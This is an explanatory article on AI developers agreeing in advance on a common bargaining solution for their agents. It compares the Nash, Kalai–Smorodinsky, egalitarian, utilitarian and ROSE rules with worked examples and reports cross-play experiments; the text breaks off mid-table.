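# Agreeing in advance on a shared bargaining solution among AI developers

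## The proposal and the bargaining terms it uses

A shared bargaining solution is a common rule for dividing gains that rival AI developers would agree on before releasing agents that have to deal with one another. The proposal comes from research on cooperation among AI systems and uses terms from bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties split a benefit they can only obtain together. It has become less hypothetical as companies hand negotiations over to software. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists supply-chain contracts, radio spectrum and legal disputes among the areas where AI agents increasingly act as intermediaries.

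Suppose two companies can run a joint venture on either of two plans. Plan B would bring the first company 4 million and the second 1 million, while Plan S would bring each of them 2 million. Each company leaves the choice to its agent. The agents must commit at the same moment, and if they commit to different plans, the venture collapses and neither company gets anything. The first company's developer built its agent to seek the largest total gain, and the second company's developer built its agent to protect whichever party comes off worse. Both are respectable ideas of fairness. But the venture collapses, because the first agent commits to B, where the total is 5 million instead of 4 million, and the second commits to S, where the worse-off party gets 2 million instead of 1 million.

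### The terms

Game theorists call this an asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to go to a concert together but disagree about which composer to hear. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the game with these payoffs as a minimal case of a *bargaining problem*, in which everyone would do better under any of several agreements than under none, but the parties rank those agreements differently. What each party gets if they reach no agreement is the *disagreement point*, here zero for both. It determines which agreements are worth having. For example, if the second company could earn 1.5 million elsewhere, plan B would drop out.

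The *Pareto frontier* consists of the outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. Both plans lie on it, and so does any lottery between them. Both plans are also *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither company could do better by changing only its own agent's choice. This does little to help the agents choose the same plan, because both plans are equilibria.

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome from any set of possible outcomes and a disagreement point. One way to define such a rule is to write down a *welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes for all parties together, and to take the outcome with the highest score. The first agent's welfare function is utilitarian and adds up the gains. The second agent's is egalitarian and looks only at the smallest gain. The mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the parties' gains over the disagreement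 point, and in this game his rule favours a fair coin toss between the plans. (The Nash solution and the Nash equilibrium share an inventor and not much else.)

| Outcome (gains in millions) | First company | Second company | Sum (utilitarian) | Smaller gain (egalitarian) | Product (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both agents choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
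| Both follow one fair coin toss (expected gains) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| The agents choose different plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The collapse does not depend on selfishness. If the two agents were swapped, so that the first company's agent protected the worse-off party and the second company's agent sought the largest total, each would commit to the plan its own company likes less, and they would still fail to agree. The example assumes that the companies cannot pay each other. If they could, both would want plan B and would have 5 million to divide, but they would still have to agree on a fair split.

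Conflicting interests alone do not produce this kind of failure. If one plan gave the companies 3 and 2 and the other gave them 2 and 3, they would still want different plans, but a coin toss would give each the same expected gain without lowering the total. Stastny and colleagues observe that every *impartial* welfare function, one whose score stays the same when the parties swap payoffs, selects the coin toss in such a symmetric game. Impartiality also rules out some demands in asymmetric games. Take two equilibria with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial function must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better for both parties than (11, 1), so no impartial function that scores Pareto improvements higher can favour (1, 11). In harder cases, agents follow different, individually defensible rules for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes, which Stastny and colleagues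 call *normative disagreement*.

### How the proposal took shape

The proposed remedy is for developers, or a standards body acting for them, to choose one bargaining solution before deployment, along with rules for measuring the quantities it needs and responding to violations. Each developer then builds its agents to apply that solution when they bargain with other developers' agents. Below, *the standard* is this agreement, a *signatory* is a developer that commits to building its agents to follow it, and an *outside agent* is one whose developer has not adopted it. In the joint venture, any of the three rules in the table would have left both companies better off than the collapse did, as long as both agents used the same one.

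An obvious objection is that real agents can talk. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1984) studied this possibility in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, a Stanford report reprinted in a 1988 collection. They dropped the assumption, then nearly universal in distributed AI research, that all the agents in a system have compatible goals. In their model, each agent submits a list of joint outcomes it would accept. Any outcome that appears on every list is a deal. If there are several, a fair arbiter chooses one, and the deal binds everyone. Under suitable assumptions about each other's rationality, this method leads agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. The method runs into trouble in games like Bach or Stravinsky, because each agent has a reason to list only its favourite outcome, and if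 both do so, the lists have nothing in common.

Rosenschein and Genesereth got round this by assuming "similar bargainers", agents that expect each other to accept deals down to the same numerical floor, and by letting an agent offer a package of outcomes for the arbiter to choose from. This works in their symmetric version of the game, but in the joint venture somebody still has to choose the floor. With a common floor of 1 million, both plans are acceptable, the arbiter tosses a coin, and the companies expect 3 million and 1.5 million. With a common floor of 2 million, only plan S is acceptable and they get 2 million each. The first company therefore does better under the lower floor and the second under the higher one. The report contains no agreement among the agents' designers on which floor to use.

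That step came a decade later, when Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Rules of Encounter*, analysed machine interaction at two levels, the machines and the "society of designers" behind them. They pictured engineers from rival computer makers meeting as a standards committee to set the rules by which their products would bargain. The committee would decide what counts as a deal, what each agent gets if there is no deal, and which protocol leads from offers to agreement. It would weigh efficiency against simplicity and stability, where stability means that no agent gains by departing from its strategy. Rosenschein and Zlotkin wanted to show the committee what each protocol offers and leave the choice to it.

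Their standards each covered one narrow domain, which is much of the reason they are tidy. In a favourite example, two postmen swap letters to shorten their rounds, and an agent's gain is the distance it no longer has to travel. Both gains are in the same unit, and anyone with a map can compute the fallback, though an agent could sometimes profit by lying about its letters. A standard for AI agents in general would have to do without a common unit or else work domain by domain.

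Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, applies the idea to advanced AI. He treats each deployed agent as a move in a game between *principals*, the developers who deploy the agents. The principals release their agents simultaneously, and each principal's payoff is what its agent earns. Clifton wants the resulting set of agents to meet two conditions. The outcome should be the best one by some appropriate welfare function, so that all the principals can accept it. No principal should be able to gain by deploying a different design, given what the others have deployed, so that the arrangement doesn't depend on goodwill.

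Agreement on a welfare function does not guarantee this, because different sets of agents can maximise the same function. If the joint venture repeats every month, two agents that both follow Nash's rule might both alternate between the plans, which yields the right average gains of 3 and 1.5. But if one starts with B and the other with S, they choose different plans every month. In Clifton's more realistic example, two teams each train a population of agents to be fair to others in that population. The two populations probably settle into different equilibria, and agents from one may do disastrously against agents from the other.

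Agreeing on a bargaining solution also leaves a gap when agents lack relevant information. Suppose one agent threatens another, and the target does not know whether the threat is real. If the threatening agent overestimates how seriously the target takes the threat, it may commit to carrying it out. If the target then refuses, the threat goes ahead, which is the worst outcome for both. Clifton therefore wants principals to agree on how their agents form such estimates, for instance by adopting one measure of how well an estimate fits the data both sides have observed. The term "a shared bargaining solution" thus refers to an agreement that covers more than the solution itself.

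### What developers would actually fix

Stefan Torges turned this into a question about developers in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written in March 2021 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that also supported Clifton's work. Torges argues that making each AI system faithful to its own developer would not be enough to prevent conflict. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to it.

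Torges also doubts that more capable agents could sort the matter out later. An agent that accepts any offer is easy to exploit, so agents may come to refuse offers below some standard of fairness, whether through competition in training, imitation of people or a developer's choice. Two agents with different standards would then have to bargain over which standard to use, which is another bargaining problem. Torges accepts that sufficiently reasonable agents might reach common principles through deliberation, but he sees no guarantee that development will select for that kind of reasoning. This regress argument seems to show that intelligence alone does not determine which of several defensible rules agents will use, but it does not establish how often agents would refuse to compromise in practice.

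Torges lists four things that developers might fix, depending on how they end up building their systems:

1. A welfare function for the systems to maximise jointly, with policies for identifying and punishing defections.
2. The procedure for resolving high-stakes negotiations. In one such procedure each agent reports its own model of the situation, an agreed method combines the reports into a single game, and an agreed solution picks the outcome of that game.
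3. The parts of the instructions for human trainers that bear on bargaining, so that the people who approve or reject an agent's behaviour in training do so on the same grounds at every company.
4. Written guidelines for behaviour in high-stakes bargaining, for systems that take instructions in ordinary language.

Agreeing on a welfare function comes closest to the pure form of the proposal. Clifton and Riché (2020) built a small working version in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. Their agent learns two policies side by side, one that maximises the sum of both agents' rewards and one that minimises the counterpart's reward. Because the agent sees only its counterpart's actions, it uses a statistical test to check whether they fit an agent that is learning to maximise the same sum. It cooperates as long as they do, and otherwise switches to the punishing policy for one round of play.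 The method assumes that both designers chose the same welfare function and the same class of learning algorithms. An honest agent with another idea of fairness could fail the test and appear to be cheating.

The bargaining terms need a separate item for procedure because agents can fail to agree even when nobody disputes what is fair. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a rights holder's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a user's agent that walks away after two. These agents cannot reach a deal even if both would consider the same price fair, and the same mismatch can repeat across thousands of simultaneous negotiations before a human notices. Clifton suggests that developers who cannot coordinate on the whole design of their agents could at least agree on a common procedure for bargaining in the most dangerous encounters.

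### Why a formula is hard to install

Rosenschein and Zlotkin could assume that a designer who chose a rule could program it. A modern agent acquires most of its behaviour through training, and its way of dividing gains may exist only implicitly in what it has learned, so a developer may have no line of code to replace. Torges concludes that developers probably could not coordinate directly on decision rules. They would have to shape the rules indirectly, through rewards, the training environment, or restrictions on what an agent can learn. Even this control is loose, because the same training procedure can produce incompatible agents from different random starting points. Training data can also introduce a rule that nobody chose. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* warns that models fitted to records of past negotiations reproduce the power imbalances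 and biases in those records.

A welfare function also needs gains expressed as numbers, and an agent built on a language model may have no explicit measure of how much its principal values an outcome. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) holds that only a narrow class of agents can negotiate by revealing such measures. It proposes that language-model agents make commitments to each other in terms of values and test a deal by asking whether it is justifiable to each party. It also expects agents without shared norms to be prone to failures of cooperation, so its alternative needs common ground too, expressed in words rather than numbers. For agents of this kind, shared training instructions and written guidelines look like the practicable items on Torges's list. They are also the vaguest, so two companies could adopt the same sentence about fairness and train different behaviour from it.

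If an agent's bargaining were handled by a separate module, developers could standardise that module without standardising the rest of the agent. Torges notes that a third party might sell a module that performs well enough for every developer to adopt it without an agreement.

### Building one system instead

A reader of Clifton's post objected that principals able to coordinate this closely might as well deploy one agent instead of two. Torges takes that option seriously. Developers could run a joint engineering project or merge, which would leave only one system. He thinks this would be better for the world because it would eliminate the bargaining problem, ease the race between developers and be harder to back out of than a promise to build compatible agents.

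Torges nonetheless finds weak reasons to expect developers to prefer compatible systems to a single joint one, because compatible systems would need less oversight. Two organisations that merge their teams need a governing structure for as long as the project lasts. An agreement on compatible features would need little enforcement, he argues, because a mismatch hurts both sides. This difference grows with the number of developers. Torges knew of no case in which parties had merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. Joint projects such as CERN and Concorde existed to share expenses, and people have generally used standards and conventions for coordination problems.

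The founders of a joint system would also have to choose a bargaining solution, because they would have to decide how the system trades off their goals or how to split the shares. They would be having the same dispute, but only once and between people. A joint system hardly suits everyday commerce. A buyer and a seller have opposed interests in the price, and a single system acting for both would need a rule for dividing the gain between them.

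### What has to be true

The case for a standard rests on five premises:

1. Separately built agents will clash over fair splits, often enough and at enough cost to be worth preventing. If talk, experience or similar training brings them together anyway, a standard has little left to do.
2. Developers can choose one solution that serves across many kinds of bargain. Three well-known rules already give three answers in a game with two plans.
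3. Rivals will adopt the same solution even though each candidate favours some of them. Torges's hope is that developers know too little about who would gain from which rule to fight over it.
4. Signatories will comply. A company gains nothing by choosing the wrong plan in the joint venture, but it might gain a good deal by misreporting what the plans are worth to it.
5. The standard survives contact with outside agents, including agents whose developers know exactly how a signatory's agent will respond and design against it.

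## Which solution to choose

A standard has to specify a rule, and the obvious candidates disagree even in simple problems. The joint venture involved the Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian rules. A fourth candidate, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Bargaining theorists have identified the properties that distinguish these rules, and one example can show most of these properties.

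Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, share a laboratory instrument that runs for 100 hours a month, and their agents divide the hours. Each agent measures its company's gain in *utility*, a number that expresses how strongly the company prefers one outcome to another. An hour adds 1 to Alder's utility and 0.5 to Birch's, but Alder can use at most 60 hours. The companies cannot pay each other, and if the agents fail to agree, neither company uses the instrument. If u1 is Alder's gain and u2 is Birch's, the Pareto frontier is the line u1/100 + u2/50 = 1 up to u1 = 60, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

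### Four rules, four answers

The *Nash solution* maximises the product (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), where d1 and d2 are the payoffs at the disagreement point. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much the chance to bargain should be worth to two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences completely. He derived the product from conditions that any answer should meet. In the example, u1 × (50 − u1/2) is largest at u1 = 50, so each company gets half the hours, which gives Alder a gain of 50 and Birch a gain of 25.

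Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different conditions and derived a different rule. Each party's maximum is the most it could gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives both parties the same fraction of their maximums and makes that fraction as large as possible. Alder's maximum is 60 and Birch's is 50. The largest fraction both can get is 62.5%, which gives Alder 37.5 and Birch 31.25.

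The *egalitarian solution* maximises the smaller of u1 − d1 and u2 − d2. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced the family of rules it belongs to, which fix the ratio of the parties' gains in advance. The egalitarian solution sets that ratio at one to one, so both companies gain 33.3, and Birch needs two-thirds of the hours to gain that much.

The *utilitarian solution* maximises u1 + u2. Stastny and colleagues credit it to a 1955 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. He argued that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if society and every individual rank gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. The version here weights everyone equally. Alder gets twice as much out of an hour as Birch does, so it receives all the hours it can use, and the gains are 60 and 20.

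Suppose that Alder's agent is utilitarian and Birch's is egalitarian. They demand 60 and 33.3, which would take 126.7 hours when only 100 are available. If the rules are swapped, Alder's agent demands 33.3 and Birch's demands 20. Both demands can be met, but 26.7 hours go unused, which would have been worth 26.7 to Alder or 13.3 to Birch. Mismatched rules can therefore waste gains without causing a conflict that would alert the developers.

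### What the axioms require

An *axiom* in this field is a property that a rule should have in every bargaining problem. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the main axioms and the rules they single out.

*Pareto optimality* requires that neither party could gain more without the other losing. *Symmetry* requires equal gains whenever the problem looks the same after the parties swap places. Few people object to Pareto optimality, and all four rules come close to satisfying it, although the egalitarian rule can fall short. Symmetry is a more substantial choice than it looks, because it suits parties with equal bargaining power. *Weighted Nash rules*, which raise each gain in the product to a power that reflects the party's strength, keep all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. Developers who adopt the plain Nash rule therefore agree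 that no company's agent counts for more than another's.

*Scale invariance* requires that multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leave the agreement unchanged. The new numbers describe the same preferences, so they should lead to the same division of hours. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if the parties would pick an outcome from a large set, they also pick it from any subset that contains it. Nash reasoned that two people who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to agree not to consider other outcomes.

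Nash proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties, and the instrument example illustrates the proof. Doubling Birch's utilities moves the Nash point to (50, 50). Without Alder's 60-hour cap, the frontier is then the line u1 + u2 = 100, which is symmetric, so Pareto optimality and symmetry leave only (50, 50). Restoring the cap removes only outcomes other than (50, 50), so by independence the solution doesn't change. By scale invariance, halving Birch's utilities to restore the original units then gives (50, 25).

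Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected independence. Without the cap, Alder could get at most 100 hours, and their rule would give (50, 25), just as Nash's does. The cap removes only outcomes in which Alder would get more than 60 hours, but by lowering the most Alder could get, it reduces Alder's gain under their rule to 37.5 hours.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with *individual monotonicity*. If new agreements become possible and the other party's best hope stays the same, a party should not end up with less. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose an engineer finds a joint schedule that would give each company 40. Neither company's best hope changes, but the Nash solution moves from (50, 25) to (40, 40), so Alder loses 10. If the engineer works for Alder, Alder has a reason to keep the discovery quiet. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (43.6, 36.4), and both companies gain.

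Developers cannot have both independence and monotonicity within the usual class of rules. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* points out that each property, added to the other standard axioms, singles out a different rule.

*Strong monotonicity* goes further and requires that nobody lose when the set of possible agreements grows in any way. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks this property, since lifting Alder's cap in the example reduces Birch's gain from 31.25 to 25, although Stastny and colleagues list the rule as having it under another name. The egalitarian rule has it and, according to Kıbrıs, is the only rule that combines it with symmetry, a slightly weaker form of Pareto optimality, and indifference to added constants. The utilitarian rule satisfies independence but none of the monotonicity axioms. If Alder could use all 100 hours, it would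 leave Birch with nothing.

| Rule | Original problem | Alder's cap lifted to 100 | Schedule worth (40, 40) added | Birch's utilities tripled, result in original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 25) | (50, 25) | (40, 40) | (50, 25) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (37.5, 31.25) | (50, 25) | (43.6, 36.4) | (37.5, 31.25) |
| Egalitarian | (33.3, 33.3) | (33.3, 33.3) | (40, 40) | (60, 20) |
| Utilitarian | (60, 20) | (100, 0) | anything from (40, 40) to (60, 20) | (0, 50) |

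### Whose units count

The last column shows the main difficulty with the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, which is that their results depend on the scale each agent uses. Birch's agent now scores each hour at 1.5 instead of 0.5, although the instrument and the companies' preferences are unchanged. The utilitarian rule gives Birch every hour because Birch now counts as the more productive user. The egalitarian rule gives Birch less, only 20 in the original units, because Birch now counts as gaining more easily. The deal (60, 20) is therefore utilitarian on one scale and egalitarian on the other. Nash's rule chooses the same deal on both scales because tripling one factor triples every product, so the same deal still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also chooses the same deal on both scales, because Birch's gain and Birch's maximum triple together.

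*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) traces this to two views of what the numbers mean. On one view, they represent only each party's own preferences, so comparing Alder's 50 with Birch's 25 is meaningless. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules fit this view. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules rely on the other view, that the numbers measure something real, such as willingness to pay. Developers who wanted either of those rules would first have to agree on a common scale, and a company's share could depend heavily on that scale.

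Money can serve as the scale in much of commerce. Nash noted that if each party's utility is roughly proportional to money and the parties can pay each other, his solution gives both the same profit. With payments allowed, Alder and Birch could earn 80 between them and take 40 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same answer, while the utilitarian rule requires the total of 80 but doesn't determine the split. This removes much of the dispute over formulas for ordinary trade between companies. The dispute remains where payments are impossible, where the stakes are large enough that an extra million means more to one side than to the other, or where the parties care about things with no market price.

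Another way to get a scale is to set each party's fallback at 0 and its best possible outcome at 1. The egalitarian rule then becomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so a seemingly technical choice of units can replace one idea of fairness with another.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of AI agents, uses this problem to argue for Nash's rule in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022). Utilitarians and egalitarians both need weights to make utilities comparable, and under some choice of weights they recommend the same outcome. In the instrument problem, these weights come from doubling Birch's utilities. Both companies then gain 50 at the Nash point, as an egalitarian wants, and no other outcome has a total above 100, as a utilitarian wants. The argument is attractive because it appeals to both sides without requiring anyone to say how Alder's satisfaction compares with Birch's.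 But the weights are derived from the solution itself, so someone who believes that an hour really does matter more to Birch has no reason to accept them.

### What the agents would have to know

None of the four rules works with only a ranking of outcomes. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley for two parties facing a continuous range of possible deals. A rule that uses only each party's ranking of those deals must either let one party dictate or always choose disagreement. An agent must therefore know how much its company prefers one deal to another, and language-model agents may lack that measure.

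The outcomes of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules depend on each side's attitude to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the EU wants low and the candidate wants high. If neither side minds risk, both rules set the tariff at 0.5. If the candidate becomes risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule lowers the tariff to 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers it to 0.38. Similarly, a small company that would be badly hurt by a failed deal would get worse terms because of its caution. This is a realistic prediction of how people bargain, but it is harder to defend as a principle of fairness. It also gives agents a motive to misreport their attitude to risk.

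The rules also differ in how much of the problem an agent has to search. Because Nash's rule satisfies independence, an agent can overlook some extreme deals and still find the right answer, as long as it considers the right one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires knowing each party's best possible outcome, which may be a remote deal that nobody would seriously propose, and an error there changes the result. The egalitarian rule suits agents that negotiate in stages. Suppose Alder and Birch settle first, and then the engineer finds the new schedule. If the agents treat the existing deal as their fallback and bargain over the improvement, the egalitarian rule takes them from (33.3, 33.3) to (40, 40), the same outcome they would have reached had they known about the schedule from the start. Under Nash's rule they would move from (50, 25) to (52.5, 27.5), leaving Alder 12.5 better off than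 if they had known from the start.

All four rules also leave out information that people often consider relevant, such as what each party did to create the gain. Two negotiations with the same payoffs and the same fallback count as the same problem, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. If Alder had paid for most of the instrument, the result would be the same unless the developers accounted for that payment in the fallback or the weights.

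### More parties and goods that do not divide

Nash's rule extends easily to a larger group, because the product can have any number of factors and the same axioms still lead to it alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has to be modified, because with three or more parties, equal fractions can leave gains unused. Two parties may reach a limit while a third could still gain without making the others worse off. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) fixes this by raising the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The same change works for the egalitarian rule.

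These extensions assume that everyone agrees or nobody does. In a group of five, three agents might make a deal on their own, and the simple formulas don't account for what such a subgroup could achieve. Game theorists have extended the egalitarian approach to bargaining with subgroups, where monotonicity is exactly the condition that leads self-interested parties to cooperate fully when they can choose how much to cooperate. This is a practical argument for the egalitarian approach, because an agent that might lose by contributing more has a reason to hold back.

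Indivisible goods cause trouble for every rule. The standard theory assumes that the set of possible outcomes is *convex*, meaning that if two outcomes are possible, so is any lottery between them. Without a coin toss, the joint venture's two plans tie under Nash's rule. They also tie under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because each plan gives one company its best outcome and the other company half of its best. Measured that way, the plans differ only in which company does better, so they tie under any rule that ignores units and treats the parties alike. Agents that followed such a rule would need a shared lottery or an agreed tiebreaker.

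In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no lottery improves on that product. The egalitarian rule has no clear answer without lotteries. The smaller of the two gains can be at most 6, and two trades reach that, one with gains of 8 for Bill and 6 for Jack and the other with 6 and 7. If Jack could keep the knife with a probability of seven in eight, both would gain 6.75. The utilitarian rule fares worse, because the whip, the bat and the hat are each worth the same to both men. Eight trades therefore share the highest total gain of 18, and one of them leaves Jack 2 worse off than if he had not traded.

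That last trade is possible because the utilitarian rule ignores the disagreement point. Kıbrıs suggests limiting the rule to outcomes that nobody would reject in favour of disagreement, and choosing a midpoint when several outcomes tie for the highest total. The standard would have to include those additions. For the egalitarian family, *n-Person Nonconvex Bargaining* supplies axioms that cover several parties and nonconvex sets, so developers would not have to devise their own.

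### Fallbacks, threats and the ROSE value

The idle instrument made the disagreement point obvious, but companies will often dispute it, and the method for settling it can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose Birch claims that it could rent time elsewhere and gain 10 without any deal. If Alder accepts this, Alder's gain falls by 10 under Nash's rule, by 6.7 under the egalitarian rule and by 3.2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. It does not fall under the utilitarian rule, because Birch already gains 20 from that deal. Switching from the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to the egalitarian one would reduce Alder's gain by only 4.2.

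Choosing a solution is harder when a party can decide what happens if talks fail. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory to bargaining with threats. The threats help determine the disagreement point, so a more damaging threat can secure a better deal. A standard with this feature would reward developers for building agents that are good at doing harm.

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor tried to remove that reward in *Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The sequence looks for a point that does not change when every party gains the ability to destroy the others' utility without losing any of its own. The result is the *ROSE value*, which is easiest to understand when only one side can act and the other can only pay.

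Suppose Birch has three options, and payoffs are in money:

- Birch's favourite option gives Birch 40 and Alder nothing.
- A cooperative option gives Birch 30 and Alder 50.
- A hostile option gives Birch 36 and costs Alder 20.

An older rule, the CoCo value (for "cooperative-competitive"), starts from the option that maximises Birch's payoff minus Alder's, which is the hostile one. It then splits the improvement over that option equally between them. Birch gets 68 and Alder gets 12. Without the hostile option, Birch would get 60, so the ability to hurt Alder is worth 8 to Birch. Under the ROSE value, Alder pays Birch just enough to make the cooperative option as good for Birch as its favourite option. Each gets 40, whether or not the hostile option exists.

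Diffractor proves that this is the only answer in such one-sided cases if five conditions hold. The conditions are that each party gets at least what it can secure alone, duplicate options make no difference, the outcome is Pareto-optimal, the acting party never loses by having more options, and being able to destroy value at no loss to oneself changes nothing. When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages over who moves first. Let V be the largest total the two can reach. Let E1 be the most Alder could extract by committing to an action and then paying Birch just enough to respond in the way that maximises the total, and let E2 be the same for Birch. Alder receives V/2 + (E1 − E2)/2, and Birch receives V/2 + (E2 − E1)/2. A weapon does not increase E1, because firing it reduces the total by as much as it reduces what Birch could get from its own best response.

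A reader objected that the ROSE value gives an honest baker only a cent for bread that is already baked and would otherwise be thrown away. The reader suggested that the baker strike the deal before baking, but that works only if the standard specifies when bargaining begins. Diffractor raises more serious problems. The ROSE value resists one class of threats, but some conditional threats still work. The most direct extension to three or more parties can give a party less than it could secure alone. If the parties cannot pay each other, a problem may have several ROSE points, and they would have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor proposes repeating the procedure on the remaining dispute, which should shrink with each round. Agents would also need to know every action open to the other side, whereas Nash's rule requires only the possible outcomes and a fallback. The ROSE value illustrates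 a property that a standard should probably have, but it is still closer to a research programme than to a specification.

### Where each rule has its best claim

Nash's rule is the most plausible match for what self-interested parties would agree to without a standard. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two parties take turns making offers over a divisible good, and delay leaves them worse off. The game has a single stable outcome, which approaches the Nash solution as the parties become more patient. Eric van Damme's procedure, in which each party proposes a rule, also leads to Nash's for a large class of rules. If developers expect this kind of bargaining anyway, they give up little by adopting Nash's rule, and they avoid the haggling. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has similar support, however, since Hervé Moulin designed a game that leads to it.

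The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule may be easier to explain to the companies bound by it. Alder and Birch each get 62.5% of their best possible result, and neither needs to understand the other's units. The rule also removes some of the reasons to hide a discovery. Its weakness is that both companies have to find each other's best possible result credible.

The egalitarian rule suits developers best when they already trust a common scale for measuring benefits and expect the range of possible outcomes to keep growing. No signatory would then have reason to resist an improvement for fear of losing its share. But the rule can give up a large total gain for a small increase to the party that benefits least.

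The utilitarian rule looks worst in a single bargain and best over a long series. If Alder and Birch swapped roles every month, the utilitarian rule would give each of them an average of 40, compared with 37.5 under Nash's rule, 34.4 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 33.3 under the egalitarian rule. A company that expects to be on both sides equally often therefore has a selfish reason to prefer the utilitarian rule, but one that is always in Birch's position would get 20 every month. The other three rules would also average 40 each if the agents applied them to the whole series at once, so the utilitarian rule's advantage depends on settling each month separately.

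That dependence makes the scope of a bargain as important as the formula. It is also a reason to choose different rules for different domains. Where companies trade in money and can verify each other's fallbacks, an equal split of the profit is hard to improve on. Where there is no common unit, developers would have to agree on a scale before using the egalitarian or utilitarian rule, so the choice narrows to Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. That choice depends on whether developers worry more about inflated best cases, which distort the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, or concealed improvements, which Nash's rule can reward.

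## Evidence that separately built agents disagree about fair splits

The joint venture example guaranteed failure by giving its agents different ideas of fairness and no way to compromise. Stastny and colleagues tested whether agents that learn their behaviour fail in the same way. They trained agents in four games and compared *self-play*, the average performance of agents trained together, with *cross-play*, the average performance of agents trained separately. Cross-play represents two companies' products meeting.

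### Four games and two kinds of learner

Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and earn 1 point for every coin they pick up, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player. Both do best by leaving each other's coins alone.

The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated version of the joint venture game with the same payoffs. The other is a bargaining version of the Coin Game, in which two coins appear at a time. Players must step onto a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. The total reward is highest if the players always take the Cooperation coin, but one of them gains more from it. Under a rule that also takes equality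 into account, the other player could occasionally take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

One kind of agent in these games uses an explicit standard of fairness. It learns by *amTFT(w)* ("approximate Markov tit-for-tat"), where w is a welfare function that the designer supplies. Like Clifton and Riché's agent, an amTFT agent learns one policy for cooperating, which here maximises w, and another for punishing. During play, it compares the rewards from the counterpart's actual move with those from the move the cooperative policy would have made. If the difference suggests a betrayal, the agent simulates the next 20 steps to decide how long to punish.

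Stastny and colleagues used this method with the utilitarian function, V1 + V2, and with an *inequity-averse* one that subtracts a penalty for unequal earnings:

w = V1 + V2 − β × E|e1 − e2|

Here e1 and e2 are running totals of each player's rewards that give recent rewards more weight, E is the average over possible courses of play, and β sets how heavily inequality counts.

The other kind of agent has no welfare function. It uses *LOLA* (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method in which each agent tries to raise its own reward while accounting for how its changes will affect what the other agent learns next. After training, the researchers sorted these agents by the welfare function their behaviour implicitly served.

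Scoring the results by one welfare function would have prejudged the dispute, so the researchers let each function rate the outcome and kept the higher rating:

score = the larger, over both functions w, of (w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (w(best outcome) − w(disagreement))

A pair of agents scores 1 if both always choose plan B in the joint venture, because B is the utilitarian ideal, and 0 if they never choose the same plan as each other. The measure is lenient, since a pair can score badly only if it falls short of both ideas of fairness.

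### What happened in cross-play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents served the same welfare function and steeply when they served different ones. The scores for amTFT agents in the bargaining Coin Game show how uneven the damage can be:

| Functions accepted by the agent in one seat | Other agent: utilitarian | Other agent: inequity-averse | Other agent: both |
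|---|---|---|---|
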